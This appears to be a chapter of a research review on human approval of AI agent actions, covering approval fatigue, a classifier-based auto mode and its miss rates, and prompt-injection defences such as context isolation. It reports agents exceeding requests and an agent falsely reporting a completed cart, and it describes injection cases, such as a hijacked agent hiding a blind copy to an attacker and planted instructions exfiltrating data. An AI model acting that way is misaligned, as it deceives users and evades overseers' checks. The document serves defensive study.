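**Harmless steps can add up to a harmful one.** *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so an approval prompt that shows only this call gives the user no reason to refuse.

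The proposed alternative shows the user's original restriction word for word, next to a statement that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows, with links to the logged events that support it. A separate monitor has to track which files were made from which others, because the agent's own account may be false. In a trial with 80 volunteers, people approved fewer unsafe requests with this display than with a chronological log of the same facts, but the difference could have been due to chance. The display made no difference when the violation depended on a chain of several steps, so a single sentence may be too short to explain those cases.

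**A hijacked agent writes the description.** In another example from Kodathala and colleagues, a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss. The compromised agent adds a blind copy to an attacker and describes everything about the email except the copy. Fifteen language models acting as automated approvers all accepted this description, but all refused when they saw a card built from the actual call, which listed both recipients. The experiment did not measure how often people would notice the second address on the card, but they could not have learned of it from the agent's description.

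If nobody answers an approval request, the action should not run. Cloudflare's sample code sends a reminder after four hours, escalates to a manager after 24 hours, and stops the workflow with an error after seven days without an answer. The manager needs the authority to approve the action.

A request can reasonably wait for days, but an approval should expire soon after someone gives it. If the employee approves the machinery order on Friday, the agent shouldn't be able to place it the following Thursday.

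Systems that limit interruptions need to make an exception for required approvals. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) gives agents an interruption budget, and an agent that has used it up continues without asking further optional questions. An agent can choose the font for a report this way, but if it needs approval to pay an invoice, it must hold the payment until a person approves it, even if the budget has run out.

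### Approving a call, a plan or a result

The definition above fits a single call best. People also approve plans and finished work, and sometimes they take over the keyboard themselves.

| Form of review | What the person can see | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Single call | The exact action and its target | Earlier steps that make it harmful, and what it leads to |
| Plan | The intended approach, before work starts | The details of each action and anything unexpected |
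| Finished result | The whole output, which the person can test | Harm done while producing it |
| Taking over | The current state of the screen | Work the agent did earlier or elsewhere |

To judge a single call properly, a reviewer has to remember the agent's plan, its current state and what it has already done. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that current interfaces aren't designed to support this. Hossain and colleagues' display supplies some of the history, but most permission prompts don't.

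Plan approval happens earlier, when changes are easy to make. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that includes all four forms of review. Before starting, its agent shows a list of steps in ordinary language, which the user can edit and must accept. In a study with 12 people, participants often changed the plan to add their own preferences. One said it was their favourite part of the interface from a safety perspective.

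A plan can't contain details that nobody knows yet. "Find a supplier and order the part" doesn't name the supplier or the price, so accepting that plan cannot count as approval of the order. Magentic-UI therefore requests separate approval before actions that look irreversible. It also requests approval again when the plan changes. Three participants found this excessive when they had requested the change themselves.

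A pull request is the usual way to approve a finished result. The reviewer can read all the code changes and run the tests, and the changes don't enter the main project until someone accepts them. This works well as long as the agent's work has had no effects outside the pull request. If the agent leaked a deploy credential while running the tests, rejecting the pull request won't undo the leak, and the changed code may show no sign of it.

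Reviewers also depend on what the agent reports. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who asked Magentic-UI to add a pizza, garlic puffs and fries to an online cart. The agent reported in its log that it had added all three, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. In a later study, a redesigned display helped people find errors faster but did not make them meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

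A user can take over for steps that the agent can't or shouldn't do, such as entering payment details. In Magentic-UI, the user can pause the agent at any time and operate its browser directly. The agent then needs a record of what the user changed, or it may continue from a state that no longer exists.

The user also has to notice in time that something is wrong. In interviews by Zhou, Roy and colleagues for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), six of eight participants said they were unsure when to look, even though they could take control. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring how long a person takes to acknowledge a handover and to gain competent control, and what the agent does in the meantime.

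Showing people safe points to return to may not help them intervene sooner. *Task-State Governance* (2026) tested such checkpoints with 37 people, who felt more able to recover from errors when they had them. Their median time to intervene was 85.3 seconds with the checkpoints and 65.7 seconds without, but the difference was not statistically significant. Magentic-UI typically logs an event every five seconds, so an agent working at that pace would log more than a dozen events before the user stepped in.

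### What it costs the user

The earlier calculation used a single cost of $1 for asking. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) separates that cost into the delay to the task, the interruption and the time spent answering, which can differ enormously. If an agent asks for approval at 1 a.m. and its user answers at 9 a.m., the answer may take half a minute, but the task is delayed by eight hours. The notification distracts the user even if the agent withdraws the question before anyone answers.

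A more informative prompt takes longer to read. In the trial by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took 16.3 seconds with a short description of the action and 33.2 seconds with the display that explained its history. A hundred prompts would therefore take about 27 minutes with the short description and 55 minutes with the history display. Scores on a standard workload questionnaire also rose, from 27.3 to 43.0. Decisions took longer still with the chronological log, at 38.6 seconds, so organising the evidence offset some of the delay from adding it.

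Fewer prompts don't necessarily save much time. Yan compared people who approved every action with people who first set standing rules. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9. People with rules took 128.8 seconds in total, including setup, compared with 142.1 for the others, but the difference wasn't reliable. They also blocked fewer actions that went beyond the task. Setup happens only once, so the time savings might grow over a longer period, but the study didn't test that.

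Eight of the 12 participants in the Magentic-UI study complained about delays, and many wanted to leave the agent running while they did something else. One said that watching it the whole time would defeat the purpose. Some found it easy to return to a task using the summaries, but two struggled to work out what the agent had done while they were away. Six thought the prompt before adding items to a cart was unnecessary, though participants wanted prompts for payments and other high-risk actions. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study used the same three tasks and includes some of the same quotations, so the two papers probably describe the same sessions and shouldn't count as independent evidence.

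Leaving the agent doesn't fully free the user's attention either. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) found that people who turned to other work during short waits kept monitoring the agent, because it might finish, stall or need an answer at any moment. The agent therefore takes up attention even before the approval prompt appears. Running several agents adds to this demand. The 14 developers interviewed for *ParallelPilot* (2026) had to switch between sessions, monitor each one and reconstruct what had happened after an interruption. Another 16 developers tried a tool that coordinated the sessions and said it made this easier.

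Asking for approval at better moments can reduce these burdens. In interviews by Zhou and colleagues, seven of the eight participants were dissatisfied with checking only at the end, when the agent might have spent the whole session on a mistake, and one said he would rather do the work himself than check every step. The researchers then built a model that places checks where they should minimise the total time spent confirming, finding errors, correcting them and redoing the work. In a test with 48 people, these intermediate checks reduced completion time by 13.54% compared with checking only at the end, and 39 participants preferred them.

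That saving comes from catching mistakes before the agent builds on them, and it depends on the user being able to redo the work. It's reasonable to use the model to decide when someone should check a spreadsheet, but a bank transfer still needs approval before it runs, even if a later check would save time.

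## How often people and automated checks catch dangerous actions

A reviewer can approve a command that wipes a database even when the permission prompt names the right action, reaches the right person and expires on time. In the expected-cost rule from earlier, q is the chance that a reviewer catches an unwanted action. Anthropic published a measurement of q in August 2026, when it announced that an automated check called auto mode would replace routine permission prompts in most new Claude Code sessions.

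### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the prompt's text changed, so approving it did no harm.

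The testers refused the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. In 800 sessions it blocked a command that the tester had approved, and in six the tester refused a command that auto mode allowed.

The testers would have added little as a second check. They caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so using both would have caught 89.6% instead of 89.0%. However, someone who saw only a few prompts a day might read them more closely.

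Early in a session, the testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts they refused about 5%, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. The testers' decline is usually called approval fatigue. Fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands before they had much time to get tired. Automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes without checking it properly, may have contributed, and it can affect the first prompt as much as the fiftieth. Some testers may also not have understood the command, or not have cared what happened to a test environment.

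Computer users behaved this way long before agents existed. *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on security warnings that found people click through the large majority of them and grow less concerned as the warnings become familiar. Permission prompts are probably worse in one respect, because nearly every prompt is a false alarm. A security warning is supposed to appear when software has found something suspicious, but an agent's prompt also appears for routine steps.

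### What users do with real prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August figures, compared with 93% in an earlier post. Most of the commands are presumably fine, and a perfect reviewer would approve those too, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. We also can't tell from the rate whether the 3% that users refuse are the dangerous ones.

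Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Anthropic takes the higher rejection rate for plans than for commands as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely, which seems plausible. But people also have more reasons to reject a plan, because even a safe one may not be what they wanted. There is little to object to in a command that lists the files in a folder.

Many users skip approval prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one rule that approves shell commands in advance. Anthropic says 5% allow any command and another 43% allow a programming language's interpreter, which is nearly as permissive because a program can run other commands. The share of users with such rules was growing by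 about five percentage points every five weeks.

For the commands these settings cover, q is zero because nobody reads the commands. Users understandably choose these settings to avoid interruptions. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that frequent approvals prevent users from starting a large task and walking away.

### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic tested its own check, and it has a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. It reports that auto mode users on its team and enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests. Willison, who had earlier welcomed Meta's Rule of Two, accepts that people stop reading prompts and that auto mode is the better solution. But he notes that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

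The testers were also not working on their own code. A developer whose customer database was at risk might read more carefully, but might also be in more of a hurry. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful if it had any effect. Their 13.6% catch rate is therefore only a rough estimate for real users, but real users would have to catch dangerous commands more than six times as often to match auto mode. That seems unlikely, since so many of them have switched the prompts off.

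A more serious limitation is that the study scored only dangerous commands, so a useless check that blocked everything would have caught 100% of them. Interpreting the 89% also requires knowing how often auto mode blocks safe actions, which separate tests measured.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the ten-point severity scale, a 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database. Harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode also had the lower rate at every other severity level.

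The percentages describe only flagged sessions, which weakens this comparison. If the pipeline flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions but three in 1,000 auto mode sessions, serious unrequested harm would turn up in 6.3 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, reversing the ranking. Nothing in particular suggests that the flagging rates differ this way, but the published percentages don't rule it out. Users also choose their own mode, and people who approve each step by hand may be working on more delicate systems. The tester study is better evidence because people and auto mode judged the same commands.

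### What a prompt is worth after the fiftieth

A prompt is worthwhile when p × q × L is greater than c. In the starting case, where p is one in a thousand, L is $20,000 and c is $1, a prompt avoids an expected loss of $2.72 at the testers' average of q = 0.136. At q = 0.05, the rate after 50 prompts, it avoids $1.00, the same as its cost.

When less is at stake, prompts stop being worth their cost earlier in the session. If L is $6,000, a prompt early in the session, at q = 0.17, avoids $1.02 in expected losses and barely pays for itself. After 50 prompts, a user who has spent the day clicking "approve" is less likely to catch a dangerous action, so a prompt about the same action avoids only 30 cents and may no longer be worth showing.

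An automated check changes both q and c. At q = 0.89, it would avoid $17.80 in the starting case. It also costs far less than a dollar. One configuration that Caldwell and colleagues recommend for a similar check cost about a third of a cent per call. At that price, the harness can check many actions that wouldn't justify interrupting a person, provided that the check doesn't block too many safe ones.

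### How auto mode decides

According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, a user's rules that forbid an action or explicitly require a prompt apply before the automated check. Rules that forbid an action hold in every mode, including the one that skips prompts. Auto mode sets aside rules that allow almost anything, such as blanket approval for an interpreter, because they would let the most dangerous commands avoid the check.

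Claude Code then allows tools that cannot change anything, such as those that read files or search text, and edits to files inside the project folder. Anthropic reasons that routine coding shouldn't have to wait for a check, and that users can review the edits through version control, which records each change to a project.

A classifier, which is a model separate from the agent, checks the remaining actions, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the machine. It first runs a fast filter that answers only yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If the filter allows the action, it runs. If the filter flags it, the classifier reads the same material again, reasons step by step and makes the final decision.

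Auto mode therefore blocks a call only when both stages flag it. The second stage can remove false alarms, but it can't catch a dangerous call that the first stage missed, and it sometimes clears one that the first stage correctly flagged.

Both stages use the same criteria. More than twenty default rules cover the following kinds of action:

- Destroying something irreversibly or sending data out.
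- Weakening security, for example by turning off logs.
- Relying on things the agent has no reason to trust, such as code from an outside project.
- Avoiding review or affecting other people's work.

The classifier checks the action against these rules, then against a short list of exceptions, and then checks whether the user authorised it. The standard for authorisation is narrow. A question such as "Can we fix this?" doesn't count, and anything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve a few actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

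When the classifier blocks a call, it gives the agent the reason and tells it to find a safer way instead of working around the block. Anthropic says about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, included a block.

Claude Code returns to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If the agent is running without a user interface, the process ends because there is nobody to ask.

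The limit is useful because a low miss rate for one action isn't enough when an agent can keep trying. If the classifier missed 17% of dangerous attempts and each attempt were independent, about 43% of agents would get a dangerous action through within three tries. Real attempts are not independent, since the classifier has access to the earlier calls and will probably block a near-copy for the same reason.

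Agents that hand work to other agents need an extra check. The second agent receives the first one's instruction as if it came from a user, so every task seems authorised. Auto mode reviews the task when the first agent delegates it, while the user's own words are still available for comparison. It also reviews the second agent's actions before the result comes back, in case hostile text redirected that agent. If this later review finds a problem, it only adds a warning.

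According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by November 2026 interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan, including those not covered by the August announcement. Sessions that programs start without a user still begin with manual approval.

### What the check gets to read

Anthropic gives the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It removes the agent's explanations because an agent could write a persuasive argument that the user had implicitly agreed to something. It also removes the results of tool calls because hostile text usually enters through them. If a web page contains instructions to upload a file of passwords, the classifier doesn't receive the page's text, but it can still detect that the user didn't ask for the upload.

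This protection also withholds information the classifier needs to judge some actions. Suppose a user asks the agent to cancel a job and the agent picks job 123. The classifier can't see the list of jobs, so it can't check whether job 123 belongs to the user, or even whether the agent made the number up.

Anthropic also tried giving the classifier other combinations of inputs. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made it worse at catching overeager actions. It missed the fewest when it was given only the tool calls, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

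ScopeJudge independently tested the same design choice. Caldwell and colleagues collected 4,897 tool calls from agents doing security testing, on tasks where the easiest route broke a limit the user had set. Five professional security testers labelled each call, and by majority vote 7.7% were out of bounds. The researchers then had eight models judge the calls with different amounts of context. When the models had only a general policy, seven caught almost none of the violations. When they also had the user's request, the eight models caught between 60% and 94%.

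More context after that made much less difference. The best judge overall, GLM-5.2, improved from 79% to 87% when it was also given the earlier tool calls, but did no better with the full transcript. Claude Opus 4.8 went from catching 94% of violations to 84% as its context grew, but it also raised fewer false alarms.

Without the user's request, Anthropic's classifier blocked too many actions, while these judges blocked almost none. The results probably differ because Anthropic's rules lean towards blocking. Either way, the request seems to be the most important input to a check.

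In ScopeJudge, the five experts who labeled the calls disagreed about 11.9% of them, even though they had read the whole transcript up to that point. In any study, some of the actions counted as misses will therefore be ones that a reasonable expert would have allowed.

Catching more violations can also bring back the fatigue the check was supposed to remove. The configuration that caught 94% of violations flagged 19% of calls, and most of those were false alarms. The average run had 49 calls, so a harness that sent every flagged call to a person would interrupt that person about nine times per run.

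### Ten dangerous actions in 10,000

Anthropic published auto mode's error rates in March 2026, using three sets of actions:

| Check | Safe actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 52 overeager actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. They are realistic, but the sample is small. The 17% miss rate represents about nine of the 52 cases, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The set also leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may be harder to detect.

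In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but then treated something the user had said as permission for more than the words covered. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 tool calls and ten of them are dangerous. With both stages, auto mode would stop about 8.3 of the ten and let 1.7 through. It would also block 0.4% of the 9,990 safe calls, or about 40, so roughly one block in six would be correct. A low share of correct blocks is normal when dangerous calls are rare, and it is tolerable here because the agent usually needs only one retry after a mistaken block.

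The fast filter alone would let through only 0.7 of the ten dangerous calls, but it would also block about 849 safe ones. Adding the second stage removes around 800 of these false alarms but lets through one more dangerous action. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the dangerous action can do. An operator whose agent has access to live customer data might prefer the false alarms.

On average, a person who caught 13.6% would stop 1.4 of the ten and let 8.6 through. At the later rate of 5%, they would stop 0.5. Nobody would read 10,000 prompts in one session, but a busy team could easily answer that many in a few weeks.

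Anthropic was more cautious in March than in August. In March, it wrote that auto mode was a substantial improvement for users who had been skipping all prompts, but arguably worse for those who approved each action carefully. The August study is consistent with this, but suggests that few users are this careful.

### When the request is ambiguous

The most discouraging figures come from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote 128 requests that someone running computer systems might give an agent, such as cancelling stale jobs or restarting unhealthy services. The requests made clear what the user wanted but often not exactly which items to act on, and similar items that the agent was not supposed to touch sat next to the right ones. The researchers decided in advance which items each request covered, then ran Claude Code with auto mode on in isolated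 test environments.

The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them affected items outside the request. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142, a miss rate of 81%. It also blocked 22 of the 111 safe actions, or 20%.

The result has two causes. In 93 cases the agent edited a file inside the project folder, and auto mode doesn't send such edits to the classifier. All 51 unsafe edits went through. This exemption is reasonable in most software projects because a developer can inspect a changed source file later. But in the experiment, some of the files represented the state of a running system, so editing them meant changing the system.

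That gap doesn't account for all the errors. Of the 160 actions that did reach the classifier, 91 were unsafe, and it allowed 64 of those, or 70%. It also blocked 32% of the safe ones. Hiding tool results from the classifier seems to contribute to these errors. A person who could see the list of jobs and their owners might notice that the agent had picked a colleague's job, but the classifier had only the user's vague request and the job's name.

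Auto mode became stricter when the request involved live systems instead of test ones. The share of dangerous actions it missed fell from 88% to 75%, but the share of safe actions it blocked rose from 9% to 35%. The agent finished 32.8% of tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% without any check, so the net benefit was small.

The test was meant to be difficult, and its 81% miss rate shouldn't be used as an estimate for ordinary use. It covers one model, four invented kinds of task and the April 2026 version of auto mode. The agent's usual tools were sometimes unavailable, which pushed it towards editing files. One kind of task, clearing out stored files, produced 78 of the 115 misses, but the miss rate without it would still have been 64%. Another model labelled the actions. A human checked 50 of the labels and agreed with 44, and Ji and colleagues estimate that the disputed labels change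 the overall rate by less than two percentage points.

Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. This might help with some ambiguous requests, but nobody has published a repeat of the test on the newer version.

### Deliberate attacks

Ji and colleagues left out attacks, but Anthropic has tested them with two outside companies. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to strengthen the classifier, and Apollo then tested it on others that Anthropic had never seen. The strengthened classifier caught about half of the new attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. The miss rate across both groups fell from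 12% to 7%. This improvement on unseen attacks suggests that the classifier hadn't merely learned the examples it was given.

The second company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attacks succeeded against three recent Claude models with auto mode on. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average against the same models without any check. Auto mode had almost nothing left to stop, so the result is mainly evidence of the models' own resistance to prompt injection.

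The figures for OpenAI's Codex better show what a check can add. With full access, 19.03% of the attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, compared with 5.83% under Codex's automated review, a reduction of about two thirds. OpenAI released a new version of that review shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the comparison between the two companies may be out of date.

In his reply, Willison describes a case that he doubts any version of auto mode could handle. A project's instructions tell the agent to run an outside package before the tests, and the package steals data. The command looks like ordinary test setup, but the harmful code is inside the package, which the classifier never reads.

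For *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks in which a user asks the agent to run a tool from the project, and the tool secretly deletes or overwrites an important file. Each task also had a harmless version with the same request and command but a safe tool, so a check that reads only the command cannot tell the two versions apart.

Without any approval step, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 62.7% with auto mode. Wu and colleagues ran auto mode through the official Claude Code program, but they used an OpenAI model as the classifier and a model from another company as the agent, so the result doesn't give an error rate for the product as Anthropic ships it. But replacing the model wouldn't give the classifier access to the tool's contents. Auto mode considers the contents of a program that the agent has just written because they appear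 in the agent's tool calls. The contents of a program that was already in the project appear only in tool results, if the agent reads it at all, and the classifier doesn't receive those.

Wu and colleagues also tested a stricter check, in which their own approval model saw the full conversation but had no information about what the command did. Harm fell to 17.6% of the dangerous tasks, but the model blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. Their proposed system, Caper, first runs the command in a sandbox, then shows the approval model which files the command changed and what it tried to contact. With Caper, 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm and the model blocked 1.0% of the harmless twins.

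The developers ran these tests themselves and didn't include attackers who know about Caper. A malicious tool could run harmlessly when it detects a sandbox, or delay the damage until later. Still, the twins are strong evidence that the improvement came from seeing what the command did. A human reviewer would presumably benefit from the same record, since a permission prompt shows the command but not the code behind it.

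### Why the miss rates range from 7% to 81%

The four main figures for auto mode's misses come from very different collections of dangerous actions:

| Test | What counted as dangerous | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research's attacks, after Anthropic's changes | Synthetic attacks in records of real coding sessions | 7% |
| Anthropic's tester study | Clearly dangerous commands, one per session | 11% |
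| Anthropic's overeager cases | Real actions that went beyond what an employee wanted | 17% |
| Ji and colleagues' stress test | Actions on items that a vague request did not cover | 81% |

The first two rows contain actions that look wrong almost regardless of what the user asked for, such as sending passwords to a stranger. In the third row, the action often resembles something the user did want, so the classifier has to decide how far the permission goes. In the last row, the action may differ from a permitted one only in the name of its target, and the classifier never ran on about a third of the unsafe actions. The tests also used different versions of auto mode, so even the 7% and the 17% don't measure exactly the same system.

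An operator's miss rate depends on which kinds of dangerous actions its agents attempt. If 90 of 100 dangerous actions resemble those in the tester study and ten resemble those in the stress test, auto mode would miss about 18. With an even split, it would miss 46. A company that uses agents mainly to write code could expect a rate closer to the first figure. A company that lets agents manage shared servers on vague instructions should expect a higher one and would benefit from testing auto mode on its own tasks.

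These results don't show that people would do better on the ambiguous cases. Nobody gave the 1,053 testers a vague request and a list of similar jobs, so there is no human figure to compare with the 81%. The user who made the request does have an advantage over any classifier, because she knows what she meant.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Auto mode makes this easier by handling routine calls, so the reviewer sees fewer prompts. But the testers caught only 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session, so fewer prompts may not be enough. The reviewer also needs to know the system and see what the command will do to it.

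## What starting a fresh session removes

When a reviewer or an automated check blocks a dangerous step, the text that prompted the step usually stays in the agent's context, so the next check may have to catch the same attack. A fresh session removes that text by starting without the old context and keeping only the hand-off, which is whatever the user or the harness deliberately passes on.

### How a context accumulates

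Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTSYS*, express the growth of a context as a formula. In slightly simplified notation, it is

c(k) = c(k − 1) ⊕ [a(k), y(k)].

Here a(k) is the action the model chooses after reading c(k − 1), y(k) is the result, and ⊕ means adding both to the end of the context. The starting context, c(0), is the harness's first prompt, which includes the user's request.

If the result of step j contains a hostile instruction, that instruction is part of c(j) and every later context. In a task with K tool calls, the model reads it before each of the remaining K − j calls. If the agent reviewing a stranger's pull request reads a hostile comment at step 4 of 30, the comment can influence 26 later tool calls. If the attack had an independent 1% chance of working at each call, it would succeed about 23% of the time. Real decisions aren't independent, since a model that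 has ignored a comment once will probably ignore it again, but each extra step still raises the attacker's chance of success.

A fresh session replaces the accumulated context with the initial context plus a hand-off from the earlier session. If the hand-off contains nothing from a comment the model read in that session, the model no longer sees the comment.

Tool calls also change state outside the model, which Wen and colleagues track separately from the context. A new session doesn't reset that state. If the agent has already altered a test script because of the comment, the script will still be altered in the new session. Emails stay sent, and the agent keeps the same permissions unless the harness changes them.

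Most agents accumulate trusted and untrusted text in one shared context. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) examined four widely used open-source agents, and all four did this.

### Helpers, rewinding and withdrawn permissions

A harness can also give the risky reading to a helper agent, rewind the session to an earlier point, or withdraw a permission while the session continues. These measures remove different things:

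| Measure | What the main agent still reads | What happens to files |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The original request and any hand-off | They stay as the old session left them |
| Helper agent | Its whole context, plus the helper's answer | The helper's changes stay |
| Rewinding | Everything up to the chosen point | Some systems restore them too |
| Withdrawing a permission | Its whole context | They stay as they are |

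A helper agent has its own context, which the harness discards once the helper has answered. This keeps a hostile page out of the main agent's context only if the harness sends the page to a helper before the main agent reads it.

Rewinding keeps the useful early part of a session, but someone has to know when the problem began. If a hostile comment arrived at step 4 and the harness rewinds to step 10, the comment is still in the session.

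Withdrawing a permission limits what the agent can do in response to the comment. A reviewing agent without network access can't send a stolen credential anywhere. But it still reads the comment, which can persuade it to recommend the stranger's changes.

### Does an early attack do more harm?

Wen and colleagues tested whether hostile text becomes more dangerous the longer it stays in the context. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 user tasks in banking, travel, office work and workplace chat, with 629 attack cases. The table shows how often attacks on an undefended agent succeeded, depending on when the hostile text first arrived:

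| Tool calls in the task | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.9% | 0% | | |
| 3 | 40.3% | 35.0% | 0% | |
| 4 | 60.5% | 15.4% | 5.9% | 0% |

In tasks with four calls, text that arrived in the first round was about four times as likely to succeed as text that arrived in the second. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference to persistence, because earlier text has more chances to succeed.

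Persistence can't be the whole explanation. Three cells in the table describe attacks with one tool call left, and their success rates are 15.9%, 35.0% and 5.9%. These rates should be similar if only the number of remaining chances mattered. The tasks probably differ in other ways. A task that begins by reading a chat channel may be easier to attack than one that reads a hotel review near the end. Overall, attacks on the undefended agent succeeded 57% of the time in the chat tasks and 14% in the travel tasks.

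The zeros also tell us little, because text that arrives with the last result has no planned tool call left to influence. If the researchers grouped cases by the number of calls the agent actually made, a successful attack would add calls and move the case into a row for longer tasks, raising that row's figures for early positions. Some cells may also contain very few cases, since the 5.9% figure could be one success in 17. A better test would put the same hostile text at different points in the same task.

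### How AgentSys keeps hostile text out

Wen and colleagues built AgentSys, which uses helpers for every tool result, for example when the main agent needs the names and email addresses of a user's coworkers.

1. Before the main agent sees anything, it states which fields it wants and of what type, such as a name and an email address, both text.
2. The tool runs, and its raw output goes to a new worker agent. The worker receives the requested fields and a short record of earlier tool calls, but not the user's request or the main agent's history.
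3. The worker extracts the fields and returns them. The harness discards the worker's context, including the raw output.
4. The main agent accepts the answer only if it parses as JSON, a standard format for structured data.

A worker may need more tools to finish its extraction. If it requests one that could change something, a separate model called the validator compares the call with the user's request. The validator reads the record of tool calls but none of the raw output. If the validator refuses the call, another model strips the output of anything that looks like an instruction, and the worker starts again on the cleaned text. The harness limits the number of retries.

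Wen and colleagues also tested parts of the system separately, using GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024:

| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when nobody attacked |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 30.66% | 63.54% |
| Validator and cleaning, no isolation | 8.62% | 62.49% |
| Isolation alone | 2.19% | 56.10% |
| Full AgentSys | 0.78% | 64.36% |

Isolation accounted for most of the reduction in successful attacks, but on its own it lowered the share of useful tasks completed by about seven percentage points. The full system recovered that loss. Its advantage over the undefended agent was less than one task in 97, so it's safer to treat the two as equal on useful work.

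AgentSys reduced the share of tasks completed with four of the six models that Wen and colleagues tested. With GPT-5.1, the newest of them, it cut the attack success rate from 3.79% to 0.28% but also cut task completion from 84.75% to 74.87%. An operator whose model already resists most attacks loses more completed tasks to isolation and prevents fewer attacks, though a 3.79% attack success rate could still be too high for an agent that makes payments.

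AgentSys used 3.25 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) on the benchmark, about four times the undefended agent's 0.82 million. Wen and colleagues give no running times, but the extra model calls must add some delay, since the main agent has to wait for each worker's answer.

Attackers who know the design can target the values that workers return. The main agent checks that an answer is valid JSON, but it doesn't strictly enforce the fields it requested, and a text field can hold an instruction. In one test, the hostile text told the worker to add a field containing the attack, and 1.43% of attacks succeeded. An automated method that rewrote the attack after each failure succeeded 2.06% of the time overall and 6.94% of the time in the banking tasks. These rates are low, but the tests covered only two ways of attacking the system.

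AgentSys keeps hostile text away from the main agent from the start. A restart removes the text only after the agent has had at least one chance to obey it, so the 2.19% figure is not an estimate of how well restarting works.

Separate contexts can also make an agent less safe. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 100 harmful browser tasks. A single agent completed 10% of them. When a coordinator divided the work among two to four specialists, each responsible for one kind of browser action, the group completed 27% to 38%. A specialist that receives only "click this button" can't tell what the click is for. Other designs with a coordinator completed 3% to 5%, so the problem is avoidable. The attacker in these tests was the user, not a web page, but a fresh session that starts with a one-line instruction could have the same weakness.

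### Errors and dead ends

A context also accumulates the agent's own mistakes, which can lower its performance even when nobody is attacking it. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) compared 15 models on tasks that the user explained either all at once or a piece at a time. Performance dropped by an average of 39% when the user gave the same information in pieces. The models made early assumptions, tried to finish too soon and then relied on those attempts.

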